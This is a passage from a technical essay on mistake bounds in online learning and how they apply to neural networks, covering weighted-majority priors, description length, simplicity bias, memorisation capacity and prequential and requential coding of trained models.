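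That is 1.9 kilobytes, about a page of plain text, which is hardly enough to hold everything such a model has learned. The formula also omits a term that doesn't grow with n but could be enormous for a large network. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list the low estimates among the method's problems, under the heading of unrealistic values.

The estimates are more useful for comparing versions of the same model. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of levels a model needed rose almost exactly linearly with its estimated λ. This fits the theory, which predicts that models with a higher λ are harder to compress. However, the compressed models predicted text less well than the originals, since a rise of 0.5 in the loss means that the probability given to the correct next token typically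 falls by about 39%.

The problem with estimating λ is the sampling. Researchers move the weights at random around their trained values and record how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues checked the method on networks of up to 100 million parameters with no nonlinear units, for which theory gives the exact value. For other large networks, there is no exact value to check against. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* describes a test on a single trained model in which the 2026 paper's estimates changed systematically with the setting that controls how far the weights may move.

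Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling settings move each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and change the model's predictions, so the samples don't come from a region where the networks behave almost identically. They then measured the region in which predictions on a bracket-matching task stay nearly the same. The number of directions that the task constrains kept rising as the resolution increased, by about 15-fold over a 100-fold increase. The number of distinct behaviours therefore depends on how small a difference in predictions counts as a different behaviour.

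Even an exact λ would not give a mistake bound against an opponent who chooses the examples. For a Bayes mixture, which averages all hypotheses by their current weights, the excess loss on the next example is about λ/n, which adds up to λ log n over n examples. But these estimates assume that the examples come at random from one source. Two networks can have almost the same average loss and still disagree on rare inputs, and an opponent can choose only those inputs.

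### How much an ordinary network can store

Memorisation experiments show a limit to how much removing duplicates can reduce the number of settings to count. If a network can memorise C bits of random data, its settings must produce at least 2^C distinct behaviours, because each of the 2^C possible datasets requires a different one.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured C for small models built like GPT-2. They trained each model on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence held 704 bits and there was no pattern to learn. To find how much a model had stored, they subtracted the number of bits needed to write down the sequences with the model's help from the number needed without it. As they added more data, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

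Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits doubles the bound b × P, but it raised the average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits are redundant for storage. Still, 3.6 bits per parameter is a large amount. If that rate holds for a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the network can store 2.5 × 10^10 bits, and removing every duplicate weight setting can lower the mistake bound by a factor of at most 4.4.

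It also means that high mistake counts can arise without the specially designed lookup table of Bartlett and colleagues. At 11 bits per token, 2.5 × 10^10 bits is more than two billion random tokens, which an opponent could teach one at a time. No learner can guess a random token correctly more than about once in 2,048 tries, so nearly every prediction would be a mistake.

The models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so the figure for 7 billion is an extrapolation. Other measurements give similar rates. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Capacity stayed at 2 when they rounded the trained weights to 8 bits, but fell to 0.7 at 4 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the research as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

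A network may have learned less than it could store. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. After 100 times, they stored only 1 bit per parameter, as *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) recounts, although their capacity was the same. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual passages until they reach capacity, then memorise less and rely more on general patterns. A network that has learned only to add numbers may need few bits to describe, even if its weights could store much more.

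Capacity is a property of the whole hypothesis class, so it limits any bound that treats all behaviours equally. The intended behaviour may be far simpler than most others in the class.

### Orders of magnitude

The table applies each correction separately to a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, so b × P is 1.12 × 10^11.

| Correction | Result | Orders of magnitude removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling hidden units | 1.12 × 10^11 | about 0.0001 |
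| Duplicates from rounding, at the highest rate certified in a complete model (8%) | 1.03 × 10^11 | 0.04 |
| All duplicates, if the network can store 3.6 bits per weight | at least 2.5 × 10^10 | at most 0.65 |
| Near-duplicates, with λ = 500 and a billion examples | 1.5 × 10^4, not a mistake bound | 6.9 |

With 2.5 × 10^10 mistakes, the 1.2 billion users who each supply one correction a week would need 21 weeks instead of 93.

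The bound can be much smaller only for particular targets. The formula log2|H| − log2 K gives a much smaller bound if K, the number of settings that produce the intended behaviour, is enormous. Whether it is depends on which functions randomly chosen weights tend to compute.

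## How does a prior replace the number of hypotheses with the length of the target's description?

Pooling the votes of duplicate networks lowers the mistake bound for targets that many weight settings produce. A learner can get the same effect deliberately by giving every hypothesis a prior weight w before the first question. The prior weights can be chosen freely as long as they sum to at most 1 and the target, which is still the intended behaviour, has a weight above zero.

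### Voting by weight

The learner proceeds as in the halving algorithm, except that it adds up the prior weights behind each answer instead of counting hypotheses. The proof barely changes. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and each mistake removes at least half of what is left, so at most 1 / 2^M remains after M mistakes. The target's weight w is always part of the remainder. Hence w ≤ 1 / 2^M, which rearranges to

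M ≤ log2(1/w).

The bound depends only on how much weight the learner gave the target in advance. If every hypothesis has the same weight, 1/|H|, the vote is ordinary halving and the bound is log2|H| again. But the class can also be infinite, because infinitely many weights, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, can add up to 1.

### From weights to code lengths

One way to set the weights is to write each hypothesis in a binary code. No codeword may be the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends.

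Suppose we toss a fair coin and write down the results as bits. The chance that the first L tosses spell out a particular codeword of length L is 2^-L. No series of tosses can begin with two different codewords, so these chances add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality:

sum of 2^-L over all codewords ≤ 1.

The numbers 2^-L are therefore valid prior weights. A target with a description length of L bits has weight 2^-L, so the mistake bound is log2(2^L) = L, or at most one mistake per bit of the description. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) notes that, conversely, any set of weights w corresponds to a code with lengths of log2(1/w), apart from rounding, so choosing a prior is equivalent to choosing a code.

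When the threshold can be any number from 0 to 1, an opponent can force mistakes forever. If the threshold has a finite number of binary digits but the learner doesn't know how many, there are still infinitely many possible thresholds, and the opponent can still exceed any single bound meant to cover them all.

A code for thresholds can state the number of digits first and then list the digits. To state the number 31, we write it in binary, as 11111, and put four zeros in front to show that five binary digits follow. That takes 9 bits. A threshold with 31 digits then has a description of 9 + 31 = 40 bits and a prior weight of 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The learner makes at most 40 mistakes on it. After 40 mistakes, the remaining weight is at most 2^-40. The target alone has that much weight, so every other threshold has been eliminated. A learner that knew the number of digits in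 advance would make at most 31 mistakes, so not knowing it adds nine to the bound.

The same method works for networks of unknown size. Suppose we fix one design for each number of weights P, with 16 bits per weight, and give size P a total prior probability of 1/(P(P + 1)), which sums to 1 over all P. If we divide each size's probability equally among its possible settings, the bound becomes 16P + log2(P(P + 1)) mistakes. For a target that needs all 7 billion weights, this is 112 billion plus 65. If a network with a million weights can produce the intended behaviour, the bound is 16,000,039, even though the class still contains the larger networks.

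### Endless lists of programs

The weighted vote is older than Littlestone's paper. *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (Barzdiņš and Freivald, 1972) dealt with an infinite list of computable functions. The learner predicts each value of one of these functions from the earlier values. Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, prove the 1972 result with a weighted vote that makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes on a function with weight w.

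With a prior, the bound depends on the target's place in the list. If the i-th function has weight 1/(i(i + 1)), the learner makes at most 39 mistakes when the target is the millionth function, compared with 19 if the list were known to stop at a million. Weights that fall more slowly reduce the bound to log2 i + log2 log2 i plus smaller terms. This is close to optimal, because on some lists every learner makes more than log2 i + log2 log2 i mistakes for infinitely many targets.

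No computer can add up infinitely many votes, so one version of the learner in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) uses only the functions at the beginning of the list and adds more after mistakes. This raises the bound by one. With the weights above, it uses about 970 million functions after 20 mistakes. *Computational complexity of prediction strategies* (Podnieks, 1977) proves that learners with the best mistake bounds can need on the order of 2^(2^(cm)) steps to make their m-th prediction, for some constant c. The logarithmic bound therefore describes an ideal learner that no practical system could reproduce exactly.

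### Targets that give probabilities

So far every hypothesis has given a definite answer. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction by short programs, allowed hypotheses that assign probabilities, such as "rain with probability 0.7". The target is then the process that generates the data, and the learner is a Bayes mixture. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation.

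Solomonoff's 1978 bound limits the error of these forecasts. In each round, we square the difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability of each possible outcome, then add up the squares. Over an endless sequence, the expected total is at most ln(1/w), where ln is the natural logarithm.

The target is one of the hypotheses in the average, so the mixture gives any sequence, however long, at least w times the probability that the target gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the target's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term per round, and the expected value of each term is at least the squared error in that round.

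For a 40-bit target, ln(1/w) is about 27.7. Poland and Hutter derive a formula from the bound that then puts the mixture's forecast off by more than 0.1 in at most 2,773 rounds on average. The guarantee is much weaker for a learner that follows only the currently most probable hypothesis.

A learner can have a small total squared error and still make many mistakes, as with Doron-Arad and colleagues' two generators, whose final bits are almost impossible to tell apart. With equal weights on the two generators, Solomonoff's bound limits the total squared error to ln 2, or about 0.69. The learner can still make about 2,000 extra mistakes, because each forecast is off by less than 0.0005 and the squares of such small errors add up slowly.

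A learner that only approximates the mixture can have a much larger error on a particular target. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network trained on sequences from many sources. Training penalises the network according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to each symbol that occurred, and the mixture would have the lowest average penalty. If the network's average penalty for a whole sequence is η bits higher than the mixture's, its total squared error on a target with prior weight w can exceed the mixture's by an amount of order η/w. With η = 0.001 and a 40-bit target (w = 2^-40), that is about 1.1 billion.

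Li and Teng show that errors this large can occur by using a target that always begins with a string that the mixture gives a probability of only about w. Their predictor copies the mixture, except that it guesses at random for η/w rounds after that string. Few training sequences begin with the string, so the guessing adds at most η to the average penalty. But every sequence from the target begins with it, so on those sequences the predictor always guesses for all η/w rounds.

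The extra error is only of order η when averaged over targets weighted by the prior. So a network can come very close to the mixture on typical data and still lose the guarantee for a rare target. If the intended behaviour is rare, training on more examples of it would help. Li and Teng prove that the extra error shrinks as the training data give more weight to the targets that matter later.

### Targets that are sometimes wrong

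If the learner discards every hypothesis that a correction contradicts, a single wrong correction can remove the target. Littlestone and Warmuth avoid this by reducing the weights of hypotheses instead of discarding them. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis that was also wrong by a factor β between 0 and 1.

At each mistake, at least half of the total weight shrinks by the factor β, so the new total is at most (1 + β)/2 of the old one. If the target disagrees with m of the corrections, its weight never falls below w × β^m. Combining the two facts gives

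M ≤ (log2(1/w) + m log2(1/β)) / log2(2/(1 + β)).

With β = 1/2, the bound is about 2.4 × (L + m) mistakes for a target of L bits and m wrong corrections. For a 40-bit target, that is 96 mistakes if all the corrections are right and 120 if ten are wrong. The bound of 96 is more than twice the original 40 because refuted hypotheses keep some of their influence.

If a fixed share of the corrections is wrong, m grows with time and the total number of mistakes is no longer limited. For example, if one correction in a thousand is wrong, a million rounds include about 1,000 wrong corrections and the bound rises to 2,505, so the description length hardly matters.

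A deterministic learner can't avoid this growth. An opponent can pick a question on which two remaining hypotheses disagree, ask it 2m + 1 times, and mark every prediction wrong. One of the two hypotheses agrees with most of the opponent's answers, so it is wrong at most m times, while the learner is wrong 2m + 1 times. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* shows that the best randomized learner makes, on average, about half as many mistakes as the best deterministic bound allows.

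### Classes too large to list

A prior can give positive weight only to hypotheses that can all be put in one list, though the list may be endless. Thresholds with infinitely many arbitrary digits can't all be listed, so most of them must have weight zero. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a learner can still guarantee a finite number of mistakes.

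Lu calls this setting non-uniform online learning. The target is fixed before the first question, and each hypothesis may have its own mistake bound. Such bounds exist if and only if the class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. In other words, we must be able to divide the class into a list of groups so that, for each group, a learner can guarantee a single mistake bound that covers every target in it.

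For one direction of the proof, suppose some learner has a finite mistake bound for every hypothesis. We can put all hypotheses with bound n into group n. The learner makes at most n mistakes on any target in that group, so the group's Littlestone dimension is at most n. For the other direction, Lu runs Littlestone's optimal algorithm separately on every group. Each group's score is its place in the list of groups plus the number of mistakes its algorithm would have made so far, and the learner follows the group with the lowest score. If the target is in group k and that group has Littlestone dimension d, the learner makes at most (d + k)² mistakes.

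Putting weights on groups of hypotheses can cover classes that putting weights on single hypotheses can't. For example, the rules that each answer "yes" on one real number and "no" everywhere else are too many to list, but together they form one group with a Littlestone dimension of 1. Thresholds with arbitrary real values, however, fail Lu's test, and no learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes on them. A prior therefore doesn't remove the need for rounding or a margin in a network with unlimited precision.

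The bound (d + k)² is far from the best for a target late in the list. For 1,000 groups of dimension 20, it allows up to 1,040,400 mistakes. A weighted majority vote over the 1,000 algorithms makes at most 3d + 3 log2 k mistakes, or 89 in this case, by a result in *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020). In effect, the 3 log2 k term accounts for the length of the group's description, and the 3d term accounts for learning within the group.

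### The price of a short description

At most 2^k hypotheses can have a weight of 2^-k or more, because otherwise the weights would add up to more than 1. So at most 2^40 hypotheses, about 1.1 trillion, can have a bound of 40 mistakes or fewer. A prior can therefore lower the bound for some targets only by giving less weight to others.

The eight heat rules show the effect on a small scale. Equal weights give every rule a bound of three mistakes. Suppose the learner instead gives rule 8, which calls every setting safe, a weight of 1/2, and halves the weight for each rule below it:

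| Target | Prior weight | Mistake bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rule 7 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Rule 6 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Rule 5 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Rule 4 | 1/32 | 5 |
| Rule 3 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Rules 2 and 1 | 1/128 each | 7 |

If the target is rule 1, under which no setting is safe, and the questions run from setting 7 down to 1, every vote is a tie. A learner that settles ties by predicting "safe" makes all seven mistakes. If the eight targets are equally likely, the average bound is 4.4, up from 3 with equal weights. If each target's probability equals its weight, the average bound is about 2.

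In a large class, almost all targets are among those the prior neglects. If a network with 7 billion weights can produce 2^(2.5 × 10^10) different behaviours, as the memorisation experiments suggest, giving each behaviour equal prior probability yields a bound of 2.5 × 10^10 mistakes. Under any prior, fewer than one behaviour in a thousand can have a bound at least ten mistakes lower than that.

For some classes, no other learning method avoids this trade-off. Littlestone and Warmuth study finite classes in which every possible split of the hypotheses into "yes" and "no" occurs on some input. If a deterministic learner makes at most M mistakes on each target, where M can differ between targets, the sum of 2^-M over all targets must be below 2. Lowering one target's bound by one mistake doubles its term in that sum. Conversely, a weighted vote can achieve any whole-number bounds that satisfy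 this condition, for any finite class. In easier classes, such as rules that each output "yes" only on one input of their own, a learner can do much better than the weights imply.

### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. If we can write a translator from language A into language B in c bits, putting it in front of any description in A gives a description in B that is c bits longer. Switching from A to B therefore raises the mistake bound by at most c for any target.

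Theorists often ignore c because it stays fixed while targets can be arbitrarily complex. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* calls the constant reasonable for reasonable universal machines, the idealised computers that play the role of languages in this theory. But the theory doesn't require a reasonable machine, and Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

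The constant matters here because the useful bounds are small. Suppose a translator takes 5,000 bits, about as much as a paragraph of plain text. A 40-bit target with a bound of 40 mistakes in one language may then have a bound of 5,040 in another. Someone who can tolerate only 100 mistakes could use the first bound but not the second. People who can supply a million corrections a year would hardly notice the difference, and it is trivial compared with the bound of 112 billion from counting weights.

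A constant of that size can also change which hypothesis the learner favours. If the intended behaviour takes 3,000 bits to describe and an unintended one takes 2,000, the unintended one starts with 2^1,000 times as much weight. In another language, the lengths could be reversed. The same uncertainty affects any estimate of how many bits it takes to describe human preferences.

In the extreme case, we could design a language around the target, using the codeword "0" for the intended behaviour and starting every other description with "1". The bound for the intended behaviour would then be one mistake, and every other target's bound would rise by only one. But to design this language we would already have to know the intended behaviour exactly, which would leave nothing to learn. A short description is therefore informative only if we fix the language without knowing the target. A neural network's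 design and training method determine its language, so whether the intended behaviour has a short description depends on what such networks tend to learn.

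## Do neural networks favour simple functions as such a prior requires?

A network's implicit prior depends on how its weights determine its answers. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. If we draw the weights at random, some functions turn up more often than others, and the probability of drawing a function is its prior weight w. When all settings are equally likely, w is the share of settings that produce the function, and log2(1/w) equals the pooled bound for duplicate networks.

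This bound is low for the intended behaviour only if two claims hold. First, random weights must produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. If they do, a behaviour that takes L bits to describe has a bound of roughly L + c mistakes, where the constant c depends on the network. Second, the intended behaviour must be simple for that network, which would make L small.

Neither a simple target nor a preference for simple functions is enough alone to give a low mistake bound. If every yes/no function on 128 possible inputs has the same weight, even "always answer no" has a bound of 128 mistakes. If a network strongly favours simple functions, a complex target has a higher bound than it would under equal weights.

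### Drawing weights at random

To test the first claim, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. It has seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, almost all of which the network can compute. They drew up to 10 billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

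The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the function in r-th place has a probability proportional to 1/r. Here the probability is 1/(88.7 × r), which gives these mistake bounds:

| Place in the ranking | Probability | Mistake bound |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 × 10^-2 | 6 |
| Millionth | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 26 |
| Trillionth | 1.1 × 10^-14 | 46 |
| Last | 3.3 × 10^-41 | 134 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since 10 billion draws will rarely produce a function with a probability far below one in 10 billion. If the curve holds for all the functions, only about 1.1% of them have a bound below 128 mistakes, which is the bound with equal weights. For the rest, the bound is up to six mistakes higher than 128.

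The frequent functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 answers and measured how much a standard compression method could shorten the list by using repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions compressed well. More probable functions also tended to be simpler when they measured simplicity by the length of the shortest logical formula, and when they drew random weights for a four-layer image network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 photographs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that adding ReLU layers to infinitely wide networks strengthens their bias towards functions that give the same answer to most inputs.

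In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) returned to the seven-input problem with a network of ten layers, each 40 units wide, using tanh, an S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. In 100 million draws, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^-K, where K is its complexity in bits. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so each level of complexity received about the same total probability. With such a prior, the mistake bound for a target of complexity K is about K plus a constant, as it would be with a code.

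This result depended on the spread of the random weights. When Mingard and colleagues increased the spread eightfold, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is only 3 × 10^-39, so the bound for the simplest functions is about 45 mistakes, compared with 6 under Zipf's law. There are so many complex functions that together they have most of the total probability.

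The difference persisted after training. The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with widely spread weights typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the others typically learned simpler ones. The first group made many more errors than the second on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

### A limit in the wrong direction

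Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the bias with a result from algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of description lengths:

P ≤ 2^(−aK + b).

Here P is the probability of a function with complexity K, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The inequality implies that complex functions must be rare, but a mistake bound requires a guarantee that a simple target is common. Rearranging the inequality gives log2(1/w) ≥ aK − b, which shows only that the mistake bound can't be low for a complex target.

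A further result shows that most random draws land close to the limit. But a particular simple function can still be extremely rare, because the result only describes typical draws.

Neural networks struggle with some functions that are easy to describe. In one experiment in *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024), the task was to predict whether the sum of a list of whole numbers leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could fit all the training examples but failed on new ones, although the rule is just as short to describe.

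Copying a sequence is an even simpler task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to repeat sequences of 2 to 10 tokens. It failed completely on longer ones. "Repeat the input" is about as short as an English instruction can be, but the network's own prior evidently favours other rules that fit the short sequences.

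### Simplicity depends on the architecture

*Neural Redshift* examines which parts of a network produce the bias towards simple functions. It gave networks of many designs random weights and measured how rapidly each network's output varied across a grid of inputs. ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, the functions became much more complex as the network got deeper or the weights got larger. Making the layers wider had no effect.

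In a transformer, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it and the steps that rescale signals between layers favour simple functions, but the multiplication of signals used to relate one token to another favours complex ones. Teney and colleagues also generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. The sequences were relatively repetitive, but replacing the network's usual units with tanh or sine units made them more complex.

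The 2026 paper changes the bias deliberately. The researchers replaced the fixed curves inside a transformer with adjustable ones, tuned them for one task, then froze them and trained new networks from scratch. On adding four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic, the tuned networks learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers. Most of the gains disappeared on other tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard one. We would expect this if tuning shifts a fixed total of prior weight towards one kind of function, although Teney and colleagues leave open whether the losses are inevitable. On ordinary text and computer code, tuning brought only small gains, but these carried over better from one dataset to another.

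A short description in English or a programming language doesn't establish a low mistake bound for a network, because the constant c for translating between that language and the network's own encoding may be large, and it changes with the network's design.

### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

Gradient descent trains a network by starting from random weights and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on the training examples. It does not draw new weights at random until one setting fits the data, so the prior describes trained networks only if gradient descent reaches each function about as often as random drawing would.

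In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They stopped each run when the network fitted every training image, recorded its answers on 100 test images, and repeated this a million times from new random weights. Each pattern of 100 answers counted as one function, so there were about 10^30 possibilities.

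For comparison, they needed the functions produced by random weights that happen to fit the training images. Finding such weights by chance would take far too long, so they approximated the result by drawing a million functions from Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks with random weights.

The two methods largely agreed. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both, and the probabilities of these functions typically differed between the methods by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the gradient descent runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The correlations were similar for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of gradient descent.

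The two methods agreed much less when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. The other training runs ended in functions that the random draws never produced. The average error on the test images was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the random draws. Mingard and colleagues suggest that gradient descent follows the prior only when the prior strongly favours a few functions, and random labels weaken that preference. Wrong corrections could therefore cause more trouble for a trained network than the formula for weighted voting implies.

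Training settings also affect the error. In another set of runs, raising the number of images per adjustment from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the prior stayed the same.

If training followed the prior exactly, a single network retrained from scratch after every answer could have a mistake guarantee. Its chance of being wrong on the next question would equal the share of the remaining prior weight on functions that get that question wrong, and the correct answer would then eliminate that share. The network would make at most ln(1/w) mistakes in expectation, as long as the opponent can't inspect it before choosing a question. But agreement on 100 images is weak evidence for such a guarantee, because an opponent can ask about any image. Direct tests on much larger sets are impractical, since doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number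 of runs required.

### Trained language models

Language models are much larger than these networks, and long training takes their weights far from the random starting point. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that random starting weights would have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of giving almost the same predictions as the trained model.

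That corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits. At 16 bits per weight, the model file has only about 500 million bits, so on this estimate the random-weight prior does worse than counting every setting equally. The true figure may be much lower, because the method tends to underestimate the volume of suitable weight settings and searches only around the trained model. But the estimate gives no evidence that this prior leads to a low bound for a language model.

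Scherlis and Belrose think that training a real network probably does not amount to drawing from the prior and keeping what fits the data. They favour a weaker version, in which the volume of a whole region of good settings determines how often training ends there. In support, they found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions than networks that did well on new data. Mingard and colleagues caution in the 2025 paper that much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

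Another option is to build the preference for simple functions into training. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training objectives for transformers that penalise long descriptions. The designers would then choose the code used to measure description length themselves, but training would still have to find the short descriptions, and the intended behaviour would need to have one.

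### Is the intended behaviour one of the simple functions?

A strong preference for simplicity can lead a network away from the intended behaviour. In another experiment in *Neural Redshift*, networks were given a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, both of which indicated the correct answer. The networks were meant to read the digit, but the designs with the strongest bias towards simplicity used the colour. Networks read the digit best when their preferred complexity was intermediate, and those that favoured more complex functions did worse.

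Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when a network will give up such a shortcut. They model training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

description length + N × extra bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how poorly the rule predicts them. Suppose the intended rule takes 3,000 bits and a shortcut takes 2,000, but the shortcut costs 0.1 bits more per example. The shortcut wins until N reaches 10,000, when its extra errors have cost 1,000 bits. If the shortcut makes no extra errors on the training data, it wins however large N is.

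Marty and colleagues measured description length by training networks on more and more examples and adding up the excess loss on new examples until learning levelled off. A rule is therefore simple if this kind of network learns it quickly. They tested the formula on images that each combined a handwritten digit, a colour and a small watermark, and varied how well each feature predicted the answer. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

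A network could also pass over the intended rule for a more complex one that predicts the labels better. When the watermarks predicted the labels better than the digits did, networks first learned to read the digits and then, with more data, switched to memorising the watermarks. More data therefore helps only if the intended behaviour fits the examples better than the alternatives do, including the complex ones.

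*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, so a very simple rule that seems to solve one probably relies on a shortcut. The paper therefore recommends a prior that avoids the simplest solutions.

This argument counts against the intended behaviour having a 40-bit description, but a longer description could still give a useful bound. A behaviour with a prior weight of 2^-1,000,000 has a bound of a million mistakes, which people could correct in one year if they supplied a million corrections a year. To use that bound, we would have to show that the network's prior gives the intended behaviour at least that much weight, and none of these experiments measures that weight for a language model.

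## How short is the description of what a trained network has learned?

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that describing a trained language model with a random-weight prior takes more bits than storing its weights. But a mistake bound can use any code chosen before seeing the answers, and some codes describe trained networks in far fewer bits. If a code describes a network in L bits, a weighted vote using the corresponding prior makes at most L mistakes while learning to match that network's answers.

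The target in this section is therefore a trained network's behaviour, including its faults. The intended behaviour may be about as complex, since people want an AI system to contain much of the information that a trained network has learned.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. With 16 values, a weight takes 4 bits, so a network with a billion weights takes 4 billion bits, compared with 16 billion at 16 bits per weight. *D²Quant* (2026) reports that accuracy often drops significantly below 4 bits per weight.

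Networks can be stored with far fewer bits per weight, but their predictions get worse. In *ShamAN-Q*, Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) stored Qwen3 language models at about 1 bit per weight. The version with 0.6 billion weights had a perplexity of 22.96 on a standard test text, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 23 equally likely ones. An earlier method gave 27.56 at the same size, and the new one matched that method's published result with 0.8 bits per weight. Nominal sizes can be misleading, though. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) lists three very-low-bit methods at 2.51, 3.25 and 3.50 bits per weight.

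Even if each weight is rounded to a few bits, the total number of bits grows in proportion to the number of weights. If we train a network with billions of weights on only three sentences, the rounded weights still take billions of bits, even though the random seed, the training procedure and the three sentences describe the result completely.

### Sending the training data instead

Prequential coding describes a network through the data it learned from. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits, but only Alice has the correct labels. They start with identical untrained networks, and Alice sends the labels in order. Sending a label takes log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the network gives that label. After each block of labels, both train their networks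 on everything sent so far, so the networks stay identical and later labels take fewer bits. Bob can then rebuild the trained network without Alice sending any of its weights.

Sending the labels without a network would take 199,000 bits, and sending the weights of a trained network at 32 bits each would take over 8.6 million. The prequential code took 4,100 bits to send the labels and the network together.

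This length also limits how many mistakes the network made as it learned. Whenever its most probable label was wrong, the correct label had a probability of at most 1/2, so it took at least one bit to send. The network was therefore wrong on at most 4,100 of the 60,000 images, or 7%. This limit applies only to one run on one sequence of images, and an opponent could choose harder images.

The method works less well for text, because nobody can fully predict the next word. Even the best possible predictor needs several bits to encode a surprising token, so the code keeps growing after the network has stopped learning.

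A common remedy is to subtract the number of bits needed to send the same data with the finished network, which should leave only the length of the network's description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is only an estimate, because both lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper limits can be too low.

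Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that, under certain conditions, the subtraction gives on average at least the description length of the trained weights. But their code gives short descriptions to the weights that training would often produce if the labels came from the true source. If the image always determines the correct label and training involves no chance, only one outcome is possible, and its description length is zero. Like a language designed around the target, this code depends on knowing the correct labels in advance, so it can't supply a mistake bound. The difference is still useful for comparing networks. Across 540 image classifiers, it had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error.

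### Coding only the teacher's choices

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to leave out the unpredictable part of the data. Their method uses two networks: a student, which is the network to be described, and a teacher, which trains on real data. The sender has both. The receiver has only the student's starting weights, the training procedure and a seed that makes both sides generate the same random numbers. Each step then works as follows:

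1. The sender lets the student generate a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The receiver can generate the same list from the shared seed.
2. The sender compares each candidate's probability under the teacher with its probability under the student, and accepts one candidate. The acceptance rule makes the accepted batch a random sample of what the teacher would write.
3. The sender records only the number of the accepted candidate.
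4. The receiver uses that number to regenerate the batch.
5. Both sides train their copies of the student on it.

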